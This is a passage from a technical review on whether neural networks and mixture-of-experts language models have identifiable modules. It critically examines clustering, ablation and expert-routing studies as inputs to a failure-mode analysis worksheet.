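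$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

which is 0 if the half treats both digits alike and 1 if it handles only its own.

The highest possible modularity for two equal groups is 0.5. At 0.35, where about 15% of connections cross between the halves, the halves could show little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. The clusters that Filan and colleagues found in small networks had most of their weight on connections outside the cluster. Those networks were divided into twelve groups instead of two, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to assume that such clusters have functions of their own.

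### Watching a group and removing it

Researchers can study a group of neurons through ablation, also called a lesion experiment, or through an activation study, which records what the group responds to. Recordings alone can mislead because a group's activity can track something it does not cause. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a later version of Béna and Goodman's paper, uses the example of a car's speedometer, taken from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson. The needle tracks the car's speed almost perfectly, but disconnecting it does not slow the car.

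*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) used recordings to assign roles to clusters. The method lists each neuron's correlation with every input pixel and every output, groups neurons with similar lists, and takes the average list as the group's role. In a digit classifier, one cluster responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and pale pixels in the shape of a 7, and it correlated positively with the answer "6" and negatively with "7". This description is nearly usable as an entry in the function column. Another cluster drew on a region shaped like a 9 but was mainly associated with the answer "2". The method produces a clustering at every level of detail, and Watanabe acknowledged that there is no criterion for choosing the best one.

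### Importance and coherence

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, combined lesions with activation measurements to test clusters in ordinary image classifiers. They built one graph from the weights and another from activations. In the activation graph, an edge's strength is the squared rank correlation between two neurons' activity. They used spectral clustering to divide each graph into 16 groups, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. They clustered both the network as a whole and each layer with its neighbors. Because different layers tend to represent different things, they split any cluster that spanned several layers and tested each layer's share separately. They compared each share with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

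A group's *importance* is the drop in test accuracy when the researchers switch it off. Its *coherence* is how consistently its neurons relate to some feature of the input, which Hod and colleagues measured in three ways:

- The class range is the difference between the largest and smallest drop in accuracy across classes after a lesion. A group that only helped to recognize cats would have a wide range.
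- The visualization score is how strongly a single image, optimized for the purpose, can excite the whole group.
- The output entropy is how undecided the network is when it classifies that image. Low entropy suggests that the group is tied to a particular class.

Two statistics summarize the comparisons with random groups. The Fisher statistic is based on where each cluster ranks among its random counterparts. It would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups, and it rises when unusually many clusters rank near the top. The effect measure is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the cluster's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference. If removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 6 points and removing a random group lowers it by 4 on average, the effect measure is 12/10 = 1.2. The table gives results for clusters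 from whole-network graphs.

| Network | Clusters from | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Class range, effect | Visualization, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Same | Activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Same | Activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
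| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Same | Activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| Same | Activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not given |
| Same | Activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | not given |

Across all the lesion experiments, including the layer-by-layer clusterings, the Fisher statistic for importance was above 0.98 in all 20 cases, but the effect measure was above 1 in only 7. This can happen if a few clusters matter far more than random groups while most matter the same or less. Clustering is therefore a reasonable way to find some groups worth examining, but a typical cluster is often no more important than a random group of neurons.

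The effect measure for class range was below 1 in all 20 cases, so removing a cluster usually hurt the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. Output entropy also showed almost no sign of clusters specializing in classes. The visualization score was more favorable, with an effect measure above 1 in 16 of 20 cases, although most of these were below 1.10. The two largest, 1.33 and 1.38, came from activation clusters in the CIFAR-10 network. Neurons that are active together should be easier to excite with one image, so the clustering method probably accounts for part of that result. Weight clusters don't have this advantage, but they still scored above 1 in most cases.

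The clusters thus seem to share visual features that do not correspond to class labels. The measurements do not identify these features, and Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth investigating. The method would give an analyst an estimate for the effects columns but nothing for the function column.

Clusters did have a recognizable role in one small experiment that used two digits squeezed side by side, similar to the paired images from the clusterability study. Almost all first-layer clusters correlated mainly with pixels from one half of the picture, and did so more selectively than random groups. This supports the idea that a task with two separable halves produces matching clusters, at least in the first layer.

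A group of near-duplicate neurons could also look coherent and important without performing any interesting subtask. Hod and colleagues argued that duplication does not explain all of their results, because activation clusters should pick up duplicates more readily than weight clusters but did not score reliably higher. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight penalties, which should reduce duplication, and the clusters mostly remained important. The visualization numbers they report for these networks are nearly identical to the lesion numbers, which looks like a copying error, so only the lesion comparison is usable.

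### Grouping neurons by their inputs or their outputs

The function of the shutdown valve covers both the signal it responds to and the gas flow it stops. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) examines whether grouping neurons by what they respond to gives the same groups as grouping them by what they affect. Two neurons have "upstream" similarity if they respond alike to inputs, and "downstream" similarity if they affect the network's output or its error alike. Neurons can easily be similar upstream but not downstream. For example, two neurons might both detect a closed loop at the top of a digit, while one increases the score for "9" and the other decreases the score for "7".

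Lange and colleagues defined two upstream and two downstream measures, and used each with and without normalization, for eight in all. They applied these to 249 digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and used an algorithm to find the grouping of neurons with the highest modularity for each measure. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. Training made them only slightly more similar. Much of the structure in the downstream groupings was also present in untrained networks, so it cannot reflect anything the network learned.

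This is a serious problem for a worksheet, because an analyst who defines items by what they detect would get different items than one who defines them by what they cause. The networks studied were small and trained on a task that may not have a modular solution, so the two definitions might agree better in other networks.

In the same study, Lange and colleagues offer an explanation for dropout's puzzling effect on clusterability. They found that dropout raised modularity more than either kind of weight penalty did, but hardly changed the number of clusters. The neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that a copy can supply the information when dropout switches a neuron off. This increase in modularity comes from redundancy and does not mean that the network has divided its task into more distinct jobs.

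### Starting from a known function

Instead of finding a group and then looking for its function, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a function and looked for the weights that perform it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the full task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask, such as only the addition problems from a mix of addition and multiplication.
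3. Give every weight an on/off switch, and train the switches to do well on the subtask, with a penalty that pushes unneeded switches off.
4. Treat the weights that remain on as the module for that subtask.

A module is *sufficient* for a subtask if it can perform the subtask alone, and *necessary* if the rest of the network cannot perform the subtask without it. The clearest results came from networks that had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own input and output neurons. Answers ranged from 0 to 99, so guessing gives 1% accuracy. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary feedforward network and for an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps.

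| Weights kept | a + b, feedforward | c + d, feedforward | a + b, LSTM | c + d, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except that module | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The LSTM's module is about as separable as an analyst could want, and its function can be stated in one line. Csordás and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network had learned addition twice instead of reusing one adder. This duplication matters less for failure analysis, which can list each adder in its own row, as it would two identical pumps in a plant.

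However, the boundary between modules seems to depend more on which neurons take in and output the numbers than on the operation. When addition and multiplication shared input and output neurons, their modules overlapped, especially in the first and last layers. A feedforward network reduced to its addition module tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM reduced the same way tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

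The modules also depended on the examples used to find them. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that the network translates into moves. The networks learned the whole dataset, but the researchers trained the switches only on examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. These modules did much worse on combinations with "jump", although the same rules govern "jump" and the other verbs. In one LSTM, the switches had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move. Modules found with easy mathematics problems likewise lost accuracy on harder problems of the same kind. A row for "translate commands into moves" would therefore cover different weights depending on which commands the analyst tested.

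Csordás and colleagues used the method to find weights that mattered for only one class in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When they left airplanes out of the examples used to train the switches, the remaining network recognized far fewer airplanes but was nearly as good as before on the other classes. It tended to classify the airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

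Hod and colleagues found no class-specific clusters, but they grouped whole neurons without using the labels, while Csordás and colleagues selected individual weights by class. Csordás and colleagues describe neurons as wires that several computations can share, even when each computation uses its own weights. A class-specific part may therefore consist of scattered weights that no grouping of neurons would isolate.

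Tests of whether a subnetwork is sufficient for a function need a separate control. Béna and Goodman note that a search over on/off switches (a mask) can find a subnetwork that performs well even among random, untrained weights, in which case the search has created the function rather than discovered it. They confirmed that masks worked substantially better on their trained networks than on untrained ones.

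### Cutting a classifier into one module per class

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) wanted to create modules that engineers could reuse and replace like software. They divided 16 small classifiers of digits, letters, clothing and Japanese characters into ten modules each, one per class. Each module takes the same image as the original network and outputs only whether the image belongs to its class. All ten run in parallel, and the answer is the class of the module with the highest confidence.

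A module that kept only the connections that matter for one class assigned every image to that class. Pan and Rajan had to restore connections that respond to the other classes so that the module could reject an image. With their final method, the ten modules together were on average 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the original network, with a range across the networks tested from 2.14 points worse to 3.45 points better.

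However, the modules overlap heavily. Pan and Rajan measured their similarity with the Jaccard index, which is 0 for modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. The average index for each network was between 0.40 and 0.75. In the networks that lost no accuracy, about a third of each module's connections were inactive, so each module was more like a trimmed copy of the whole classifier than a tenth of it.

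Another version of their method produced much less overlap, but its average accuracy was 22.93%. In 14 of the 16 networks, overlap was at most 0.14 and accuracy was between about 10% (the level of guessing) and 23%. The other two networks reached 96% and 84%, but their modules overlapped about as much as those from the final method. In these experiments, modules that distinguished their own class from the others always overlapped substantially. A fault in a shared weight of the original network could then affect several components at once, which defeats the purpose of analyzing one failure at a time.

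Pan and Rajan trained a digit classifier with too few examples of 5, then replaced its module for 5 with one from another network. Accuracy rose from 96.82% to 98.66%. But in 40 other swaps, in which each donor network was more accurate than the recipient, accuracy improved only 10 times and fell by 0.76 points on average. A likely reason is that the final answer depends on comparing the modules' confidence, which may not be on the same scale in different networks.

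### Cognitive skills in language models

Language models don't have a short list of classes, so *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) uses cognitive skills instead. The paper covers three models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Its "modules" are the weight matrices in each layer, four in the part that moves information between tokens and three in the part that processes each token separately. These modules have exact boundaries, but it is an open question which of them work together.

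The researchers collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 choose which of 53 skills, such as working memory, planning or empathy, each question required. For each set, they removed the weights estimated to be least useful, and scored each module by the fraction of its weights that remained, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model's accuracy changes. They combined the two steps to link skills to modules, then used a standard algorithm to group the modules into communities that support similar skills.

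The communities had different mixes of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the modules they relied on, the groups did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition. The agreement scores were between about −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most modules also had strong links to several communities.

A more practical test trained only the community whose skills matched a given set of questions. This changed the weights more than training randomly chosen modules did, but accuracy was no higher, and training all modules gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that these models distribute their skills across communities. The comparison is limited because each random module was of the same type as the one it replaced and only one or two layers away, and neighboring layers may well do similar work.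 The skill labels also came from a single chatbot. Still, an analyst could not use any of these results to enter "planning" in the function column for any community.

### What ablation can establish

Lesioning part of a network can show that the part is necessary for performing a task, and testing the part alone can show that it is sufficient. Both results hold only for the network, inputs and removal method that the researchers used.

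Neither result establishes a cluster's purpose. Pumps in a plant may stop if the room cooling fails, but pumping water is not the cooling's function. Similarly, a group of neurons may keep signals within a range that later layers can use, and removing it would harm many abilities that it doesn't itself provide. The method of removal can also cause damage, since setting neurons to zero may give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training.

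A part can also look useless because the test never required it. Removing the shutdown valve during normal production would not change the gas flow, so the valve would have an importance of zero. A group of neurons that matters only for rare inputs would likewise score near zero on an ordinary test set, although those inputs may be the ones a safety analyst cares about most.

Even with the right inputs, removing a group may have little effect if another group performs the same function. Similarly, if a plant has two shutoff valves on the same gas line, it can still shut off the gas after either one is removed. Dropout seems to encourage this kind of duplication, so a small drop in accuracy after a single lesion is weak evidence that a group has no role. Researchers can remove groups in pairs, but 100 groups make 4,950 pairs, and a function with three copies would survive the removal of any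 pair.

Ablation also covers only one of the seven ways a function can fail, total loss of function. A lane-detecting module that reported a lane where there was none would fail more dangerously than one that reported nothing, and switching the module off would not show the effects of that false detection.

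## Observations of how mixture-of-experts models route tokens

Engineers divide a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model into parts before training, whereas researchers using clustering or lesion studies have to find a network's parts before they can study what those parts do. Some of an MoE model's layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small learned function, the router, picks a few of them for each token. According to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), the ten top-ranked language models with disclosed architectures were all MoE models.

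### Routing one token

An ordinary transformer layer passes every token through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces that network with $N$ smaller ones, $E_1$ to $E_N$. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, describe how such a layer handles a token:

1. The token arrives as a *hidden state* $x$, the list of numbers that earlier layers have built up for it. The router multiplies $x$ by a table of learned weights $W$, which gives one score per expert: $h = Wx$.
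2. The router selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax function turns the selected scores into positive weights that add up to one. Expert $i$ gets the weight $p_i = e^{h_i} / \sum_{j \in T} e^{h_j}$, where $T$ is the set of selected experts.
4. The selected experts process $x$, and the layer outputs the weighted sum $y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i E_i(x)$.

The model does not run the other experts on this token, so it can have many parameters and use only a fraction of them at a time. In some models, the router applies the softmax to all $N$ scores before selecting experts, so the selected experts' routing weights add up to less than one.

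Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the hidden state is $x = (2, 1)$. (Real hidden states have thousands of numbers.)

| Expert | Row of $W$ | Score | Softmax over all four | Weight after selection | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 64% | 0.73 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 24% | 0.27 | (10, −2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3% | – | – |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 9% | – | – |

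The router selects experts 1 and 2, and the layer outputs 0.73 × (1, 3) + 0.27 × (10, −2), which is about (3.4, 1.7).

Some models also have *shared experts*, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed experts per layer, and each token uses six of the routed ones. The shared experts are meant to handle common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialize.

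During training, the router tends to send tokens to only a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a *load-balancing* penalty for uneven use. A simple version averages the router's softmax probabilities over a batch of tokens and penalizes the squared distance between that average and an even split of $1/N$ for each of the $N$ experts.

### Exact boundaries and empty function columns

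Experts look like ready-made components. Each has its own weights and an address, such as layer 12, expert 40, and no weight connects it to the other experts in its layer. It takes in one hidden state, and the model adds its output to the running total that later layers take as input. The router's choices also provide a record of when each expert ran.

An expert's function is the hard part of its worksheet row to fill in, as it is for neurons and layers. Antoine and colleagues point out that developers mostly split a layer into experts to save computation, and don't train each expert for a particular kind of data. Any specialization therefore has to emerge in training.

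Each layer also has its own router and its own set of experts, so expert 5 in layer 3 and expert 5 in layer 4 share only a number. OLMoE, an openly documented research model, has 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 in all, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128, or 6,144. If a model had a "medical expert", it would be either a single expert in one layer or a group of experts spread across many layers.

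### Domains, words or meanings

Developers often check whether a model's experts have specialized, mainly to make sure the experts have not become copies of each other. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) summarizes several of these checks. The reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 found that markedly different sets of experts ran on text from different domains. Mixtral was an exception. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), its developers at Mistral AI measured how much of each expert's traffic came from each part of the Pile, a large text collection with sections such as ArXiv and GitHub. They saw little variation and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic.

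A second account is that routing depends on the token itself. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenMoE's developers found no coherent routing pattern across topics, languages or tasks, but did find experts for specific kinds of token, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs. Antoine and colleagues report that in both OpenMoE and OLMoE, the same token often goes to the same expert regardless of context.

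The OLMoE report therefore supports both accounts, that routing depends on the word and that it depends on the domain. But different routing across domains is only weak evidence that the router tracks domains. A chemistry paper and a court ruling use different words, so even a router that depended only on the word would send them to different experts.

Antoine and colleagues tested directly whether routing reflects syntax, using 5,000 English sentences and six models. For each part of speech, they measured the share of tokens that went to its $k$ most-used experts. The average was 49% in OLMoE, against 12.5% for uniform routing, and 50% in Mixtral, against 25%. Punctuation was the most concentrated, reaching 85% in one layer of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. The comparison with uniform routing could overstate specialization by part of speech if some experts receive more tokens of every kind.

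Antoine and colleagues also trained a small classifier to guess a token's part of speech from its path, meaning the experts it visited in each layer. The classifier was right 75% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing the most common part of speech for each word is right 91% of the time. They consider the paths impressive because the classifier never saw the word. But the same words could appear in the classifier's training and test sets. If routing depended mostly on the word, a path would identify the word imperfectly, and the classifier would do slightly worse than a guess based on the word itself. The result is therefore as consistent with routing by token identity as with routing by syntax.

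To separate words from meanings, Olson and colleagues held one constant while changing the other. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water", and compared pairs in which the word has the same sense with pairs in which it does not. In a second experiment, they kept the sentence and replaced one word with either an equivalent or a non-equivalent word. If two inputs share $o$ of their $k$ experts, their overlap score is

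$$\frac{o/k - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 when all the experts match. Sharing half the experts scores 0.48 in DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of 256 routed experts, but only 0.33 in Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 and would share more by luck.

All six models in the study, including two from DeepSeek, had significantly higher overlap when the meaning stayed the same. The differences were small, only a few hundredths on this scale. They were clearest in the middle layers and generally larger in larger models. Meaning affects routing, but these experiments give no reason to think it is the main influence.

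Layer depth may explain part of the disagreement. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick fed the word "apple" to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in an everyday context and in a programming context. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, while the experts in later layers overlapped less. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had too little training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that in a model with 8,192 experts, "bank" shared only 14% of its experts between a river and a finance context at the first two routing steps, though this is a single example.

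Whether a router chooses experts for each token or for a whole sequence may also affect how it sorts text. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which token-level routers often sorted by shallow syntax, while sequence-level routers sorted more by topic.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* proposes that the meaningful unit is a token's path through the experts. It traces 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and finds that those in Python code, in times of day and before explanations take visibly different paths, although a single layer shows little structure. Paths would be awkward to list as components in an FMEA worksheet because there are $128^{48}$ of them (about $10^{101}$), even counting only the top expert in each layer. They also share experts, so one faulty expert would affect many paths.

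### Why similar hidden states get the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that all of these patterns have one source. The router's only input is the hidden state, and it only multiplies that input by a fixed table. Two tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores:

$$\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Here $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the table can stretch the difference between two hidden states. In the four-expert example, moving the hidden state from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) changes the scores to 2.1, 0.9, −1.2 and 0.15, and the router still selects experts 1 and 2.

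This bound is too loose to be informative in a real model, because $W$ might stretch some direction that hidden states hardly ever vary along. The three researchers tighten it by considering the main directions of variation separately:

$$\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x_i - x_j) \rVert + \text{residual}$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a hidden state that lies along those main directions. The residual is the rest, and it is small if most of the variation is along them.

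They compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layers of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, as the bound requires, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. According to the paper's abstract, similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but this result supports only "sufficient". A router for 64 experts reduces thousands of numbers to 64 scores, so many differences between tokens cannot affect the scores. If the example's hidden state had a third number that every row of $W$ multiplied by zero, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) would go to the same experts. Even similar hidden states can lead to different experts, since a tiny change can alter the selection when two experts nearly tie for the last available slot.

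The same relation held for whole texts. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts, pairs with more similar average hidden states also used more similar experts. Pairs of one web text and one mathematical text had less similar hidden states than pairs of the same kind. On this account, a domain gets its own experts only to the extent that its text produces distinctive hidden states.

Load balancing influences which differences between hidden states affect routing. Suppose every hidden state is a shared part $\mu$ plus a part specific to the token. If $\mu$ raised some experts' scores more than others, those experts would receive more tokens of every kind, and the penalty for uneven use would rise. Training therefore pushes the router to give $\mu$ about the same score for every expert. Adding a constant to all the scores does not change the routing, so routing then depends on how tokens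 differ from one another. gpt-oss-20b, which had such a penalty, showed signs of this, but Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its load another way, did not. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also had different optimizers, and Trinity's hidden states did not grow more alike with depth.

In its deeper layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a question from a difficult exam and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The researchers suggest that late hidden states may reflect the output the model is preparing more than the text it has just read.

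The basic argument is close to true by definition, but in practice it means that an analyst needs to know what the hidden states represent to describe when an expert runs. Working out what they represent is an open problem even for models without experts.

### A standing committee in every layer

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that a few experts in each layer dominate whatever the subject. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, law and business, and the humanities. Their method has four steps:

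1. Run each question through the model and record the softmax probabilities over all experts at the last token of the prompt.
2. Average the probabilities by domain and rank the experts in each layer.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, which with nine domains means at least eight.
4. Among those, keep every expert that no other expert matches or beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank. These experts are the layer's *standing committee*.

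The top-$k$ sets for different domains overlapped heavily. The average Jaccard index, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.87 for all three models. If two sets of eight differ by one expert, their index is 0.78, so the typical pair of domains differed by less than one expert. Two random sets of eight drawn from 64 experts would share about one expert.

The main results cover nine selected layers, in which committees of two to five experts received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. The full tables show a wider range:

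| Model | MoE layers | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Layers where the committee gets over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 |

The committee captures the majority of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, although the abstract describes it as doing so consistently.

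The largest shares also depend on how few experts each token uses. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six, so any four would receive 67% if the six had equal weights, and the committee with 70.5% has four members. The study's Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 to 1, also depend on how few experts are used. They were about 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3. If a model always gave equal weight to the same $k$ experts out of $N$, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$, or 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 for these models. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that larger pools of experts increase the dominance of a few, but this formula gives the same pattern without any such effect. The notable finding is that the same experts recur across domains.

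### Reading the router at the last token

That finding depends on where in the prompt the researchers recorded the routing. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, often with the word "Answer" and a colon, after which the model must produce a letter from A to D. At that point, a physics question and a law question share the current token, the format and the set of possible outputs. The overlap will be high if routing follows the current token, or if late layers reflect the coming output. The linear-router argument applies in both cases, since the hidden states should be similar. The overlap could therefore be high even if different experts handle the physics and the law.

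*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) supports the suspicion. It uses Wikipedia articles in languages with different scripts, which should be about as easy to tell apart as domains can be. A classifier still assigned only 79% of individual tokens to the right language, because digits, punctuation and names appear in all of them. The token at the end of a quiz prompt is generic in the same way.

The format of a text also affects which neurons inside experts contribute most to the output. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons by this contribution. Two multiple-choice samples from the same category shared 67% of their top neurons on average, and two free-generation samples shared 61%. A multiple-choice sample and a free-generation sample shared only 35%.

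Zhou and colleagues also recorded routing over whole texts. They identified the experts that held a disproportionate share of a domain's distinctive neurons, then measured how often the router selected them on fresh text. These experts received a larger share of the router's selections on text from their own domain than on text from the others. The gap ranged from 4 to 26 percentage points across six models, with 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 14 in a version of OLMoE. Yet both Qwen3 and OLMoE supposedly have committees that are indifferent to domain. The choice of categories explains some of this discrepancy, because chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code differ more from each other than English exam questions on different subjects do.

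Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis without multiple-choice questions, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite and web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, with one to four experts and 12% to 66% of the weight, so the multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the result. However, their "domains" here were groups of languages, such as European and Asian. Only eight of the 28 committee places in the 14 layers they list went to an expert on the same layer's MMLU committee. Chance alone would produce about one match, so the committees do share some members, but they change too much with the type of text to count as fixed components.

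Committee membership also depends on how many experts the model uses per token. When OLMoE used six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained, and with four, only 17%. One illustrative table lists average weights of 0.88, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78 for four experts in the same layer. Probabilities that add up to one can't have these averages, so the weights must be on some other scale.

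The last-token reading therefore probably inflates the overlap between domains, by an unknown amount. A direct test would compute the overlap at every token of each question, then at only the tokens specific to a subject, such as "enzyme" or "plaintiff". The overlap may be lower at those tokens, because in the researchers' case study, words like "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. The researchers also found that masking committee experts lowered accuracy, but they did not mask other experts for comparison.

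### Experts with several unrelated specialties

Lasy and colleagues offer a different reason why experts are hard to label. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so several micro-domains must share each expert. The micro-domains that share an expert are related, as anatomy and diseases are, under the *domain specialization hypothesis*, and mostly unrelated under the *superposed specialization hypothesis*.

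They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, since it seldom has to handle both at once. Load balancing may also contribute. If a small training batch contains mostly chemistry, the penalty for uneven use spreads the chemistry over all the experts, and it does the same with other subjects in later batches. The second reason may not apply to OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should contain many subjects, unless its training balanced the load over smaller portions of each batch.

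To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, and each feature ideally stands for one recognizable thing. The dictionaries had 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, the researchers then did the following:

1. Calculate the expert's *routing margin*, which is its score minus the score it has to beat to be among the top $k$. In the four-expert example, expert 2 has a margin of 1 − 0 = 1, and expert 4 has a margin of 0 − 1 = −1.
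2. Estimate how much each active feature raises the margin, and pick the 20 features that do most to bring about the expert's selection. No feature can belong to two experts.
3. Have a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activates it.
4. Sort the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

A single coherent domain would give a count of 1. Assigning the features to 50 equal clusters at random would give $50(1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 16.6$. The average count was 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE.

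Both averages are clearly closer to the value for random assignment than to the value for a single domain, which favors the superposed hypothesis. But both reference points are rather extreme. A broad field like medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so an expert that specializes in one might score well above 1. If the clusters vary in size, random assignment would fill fewer than 16.6 of them, so the experts may be even closer to random than they appear.

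In a second test, which does not rely on clusters, Lasy and colleagues repeated the experiment from the Mixtral paper on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, they divided the part's share of the expert's tokens by the part's share of the whole collection. A few experts had ratios well above 1 for GitHub or ArXiv, but most ratios were close to 1. An expert that handled only one part would have a very high ratio for that part and ratios near zero for the rest.

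The *RouterInterp* method turns these features into written descriptions of when each expert runs. A language model reads examples for an expert's 45 most important features and summarizes them. The examples include cases where the feature was active but the router did not select the expert. Another model then uses the summary to predict whether the expert ran on new text. The predictions had an average F1 score of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases found. Predictions based on a list of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting "yes" would score 0.26.

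These descriptions are better than earlier ones but would make poor worksheet entries. With one version of the method on gpt-oss-20b, only 47% of the positive predictions were correct. Some descriptions also combine things that an engineer would not put in one component. One expert covers both C preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs", and another covers medical conditions and electronic components.

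### When an expert runs and what it computes

Routing statistics show when an expert runs and how much weight the router gives it, but not what the expert does to its input. They are like a log of every signal the control system sent to the shutdown valve, which would show when the valve had to act but not what it does to the gas.

Even the routing weight can be misleading, because an expert with a small weight may produce a large output. In the four-expert example, expert 1 has almost three times the weight of expert 2, but its weighted output is shorter, with a length of about 2.3 (0.73 × 3.2) compared with 2.7 (0.27 × 10.2). Zhou and colleagues account for this by multiplying the routing weight by the size of each neuron's contribution. The committee study used the weights alone. Shared experts do not appear in the statistics, although they process every token.

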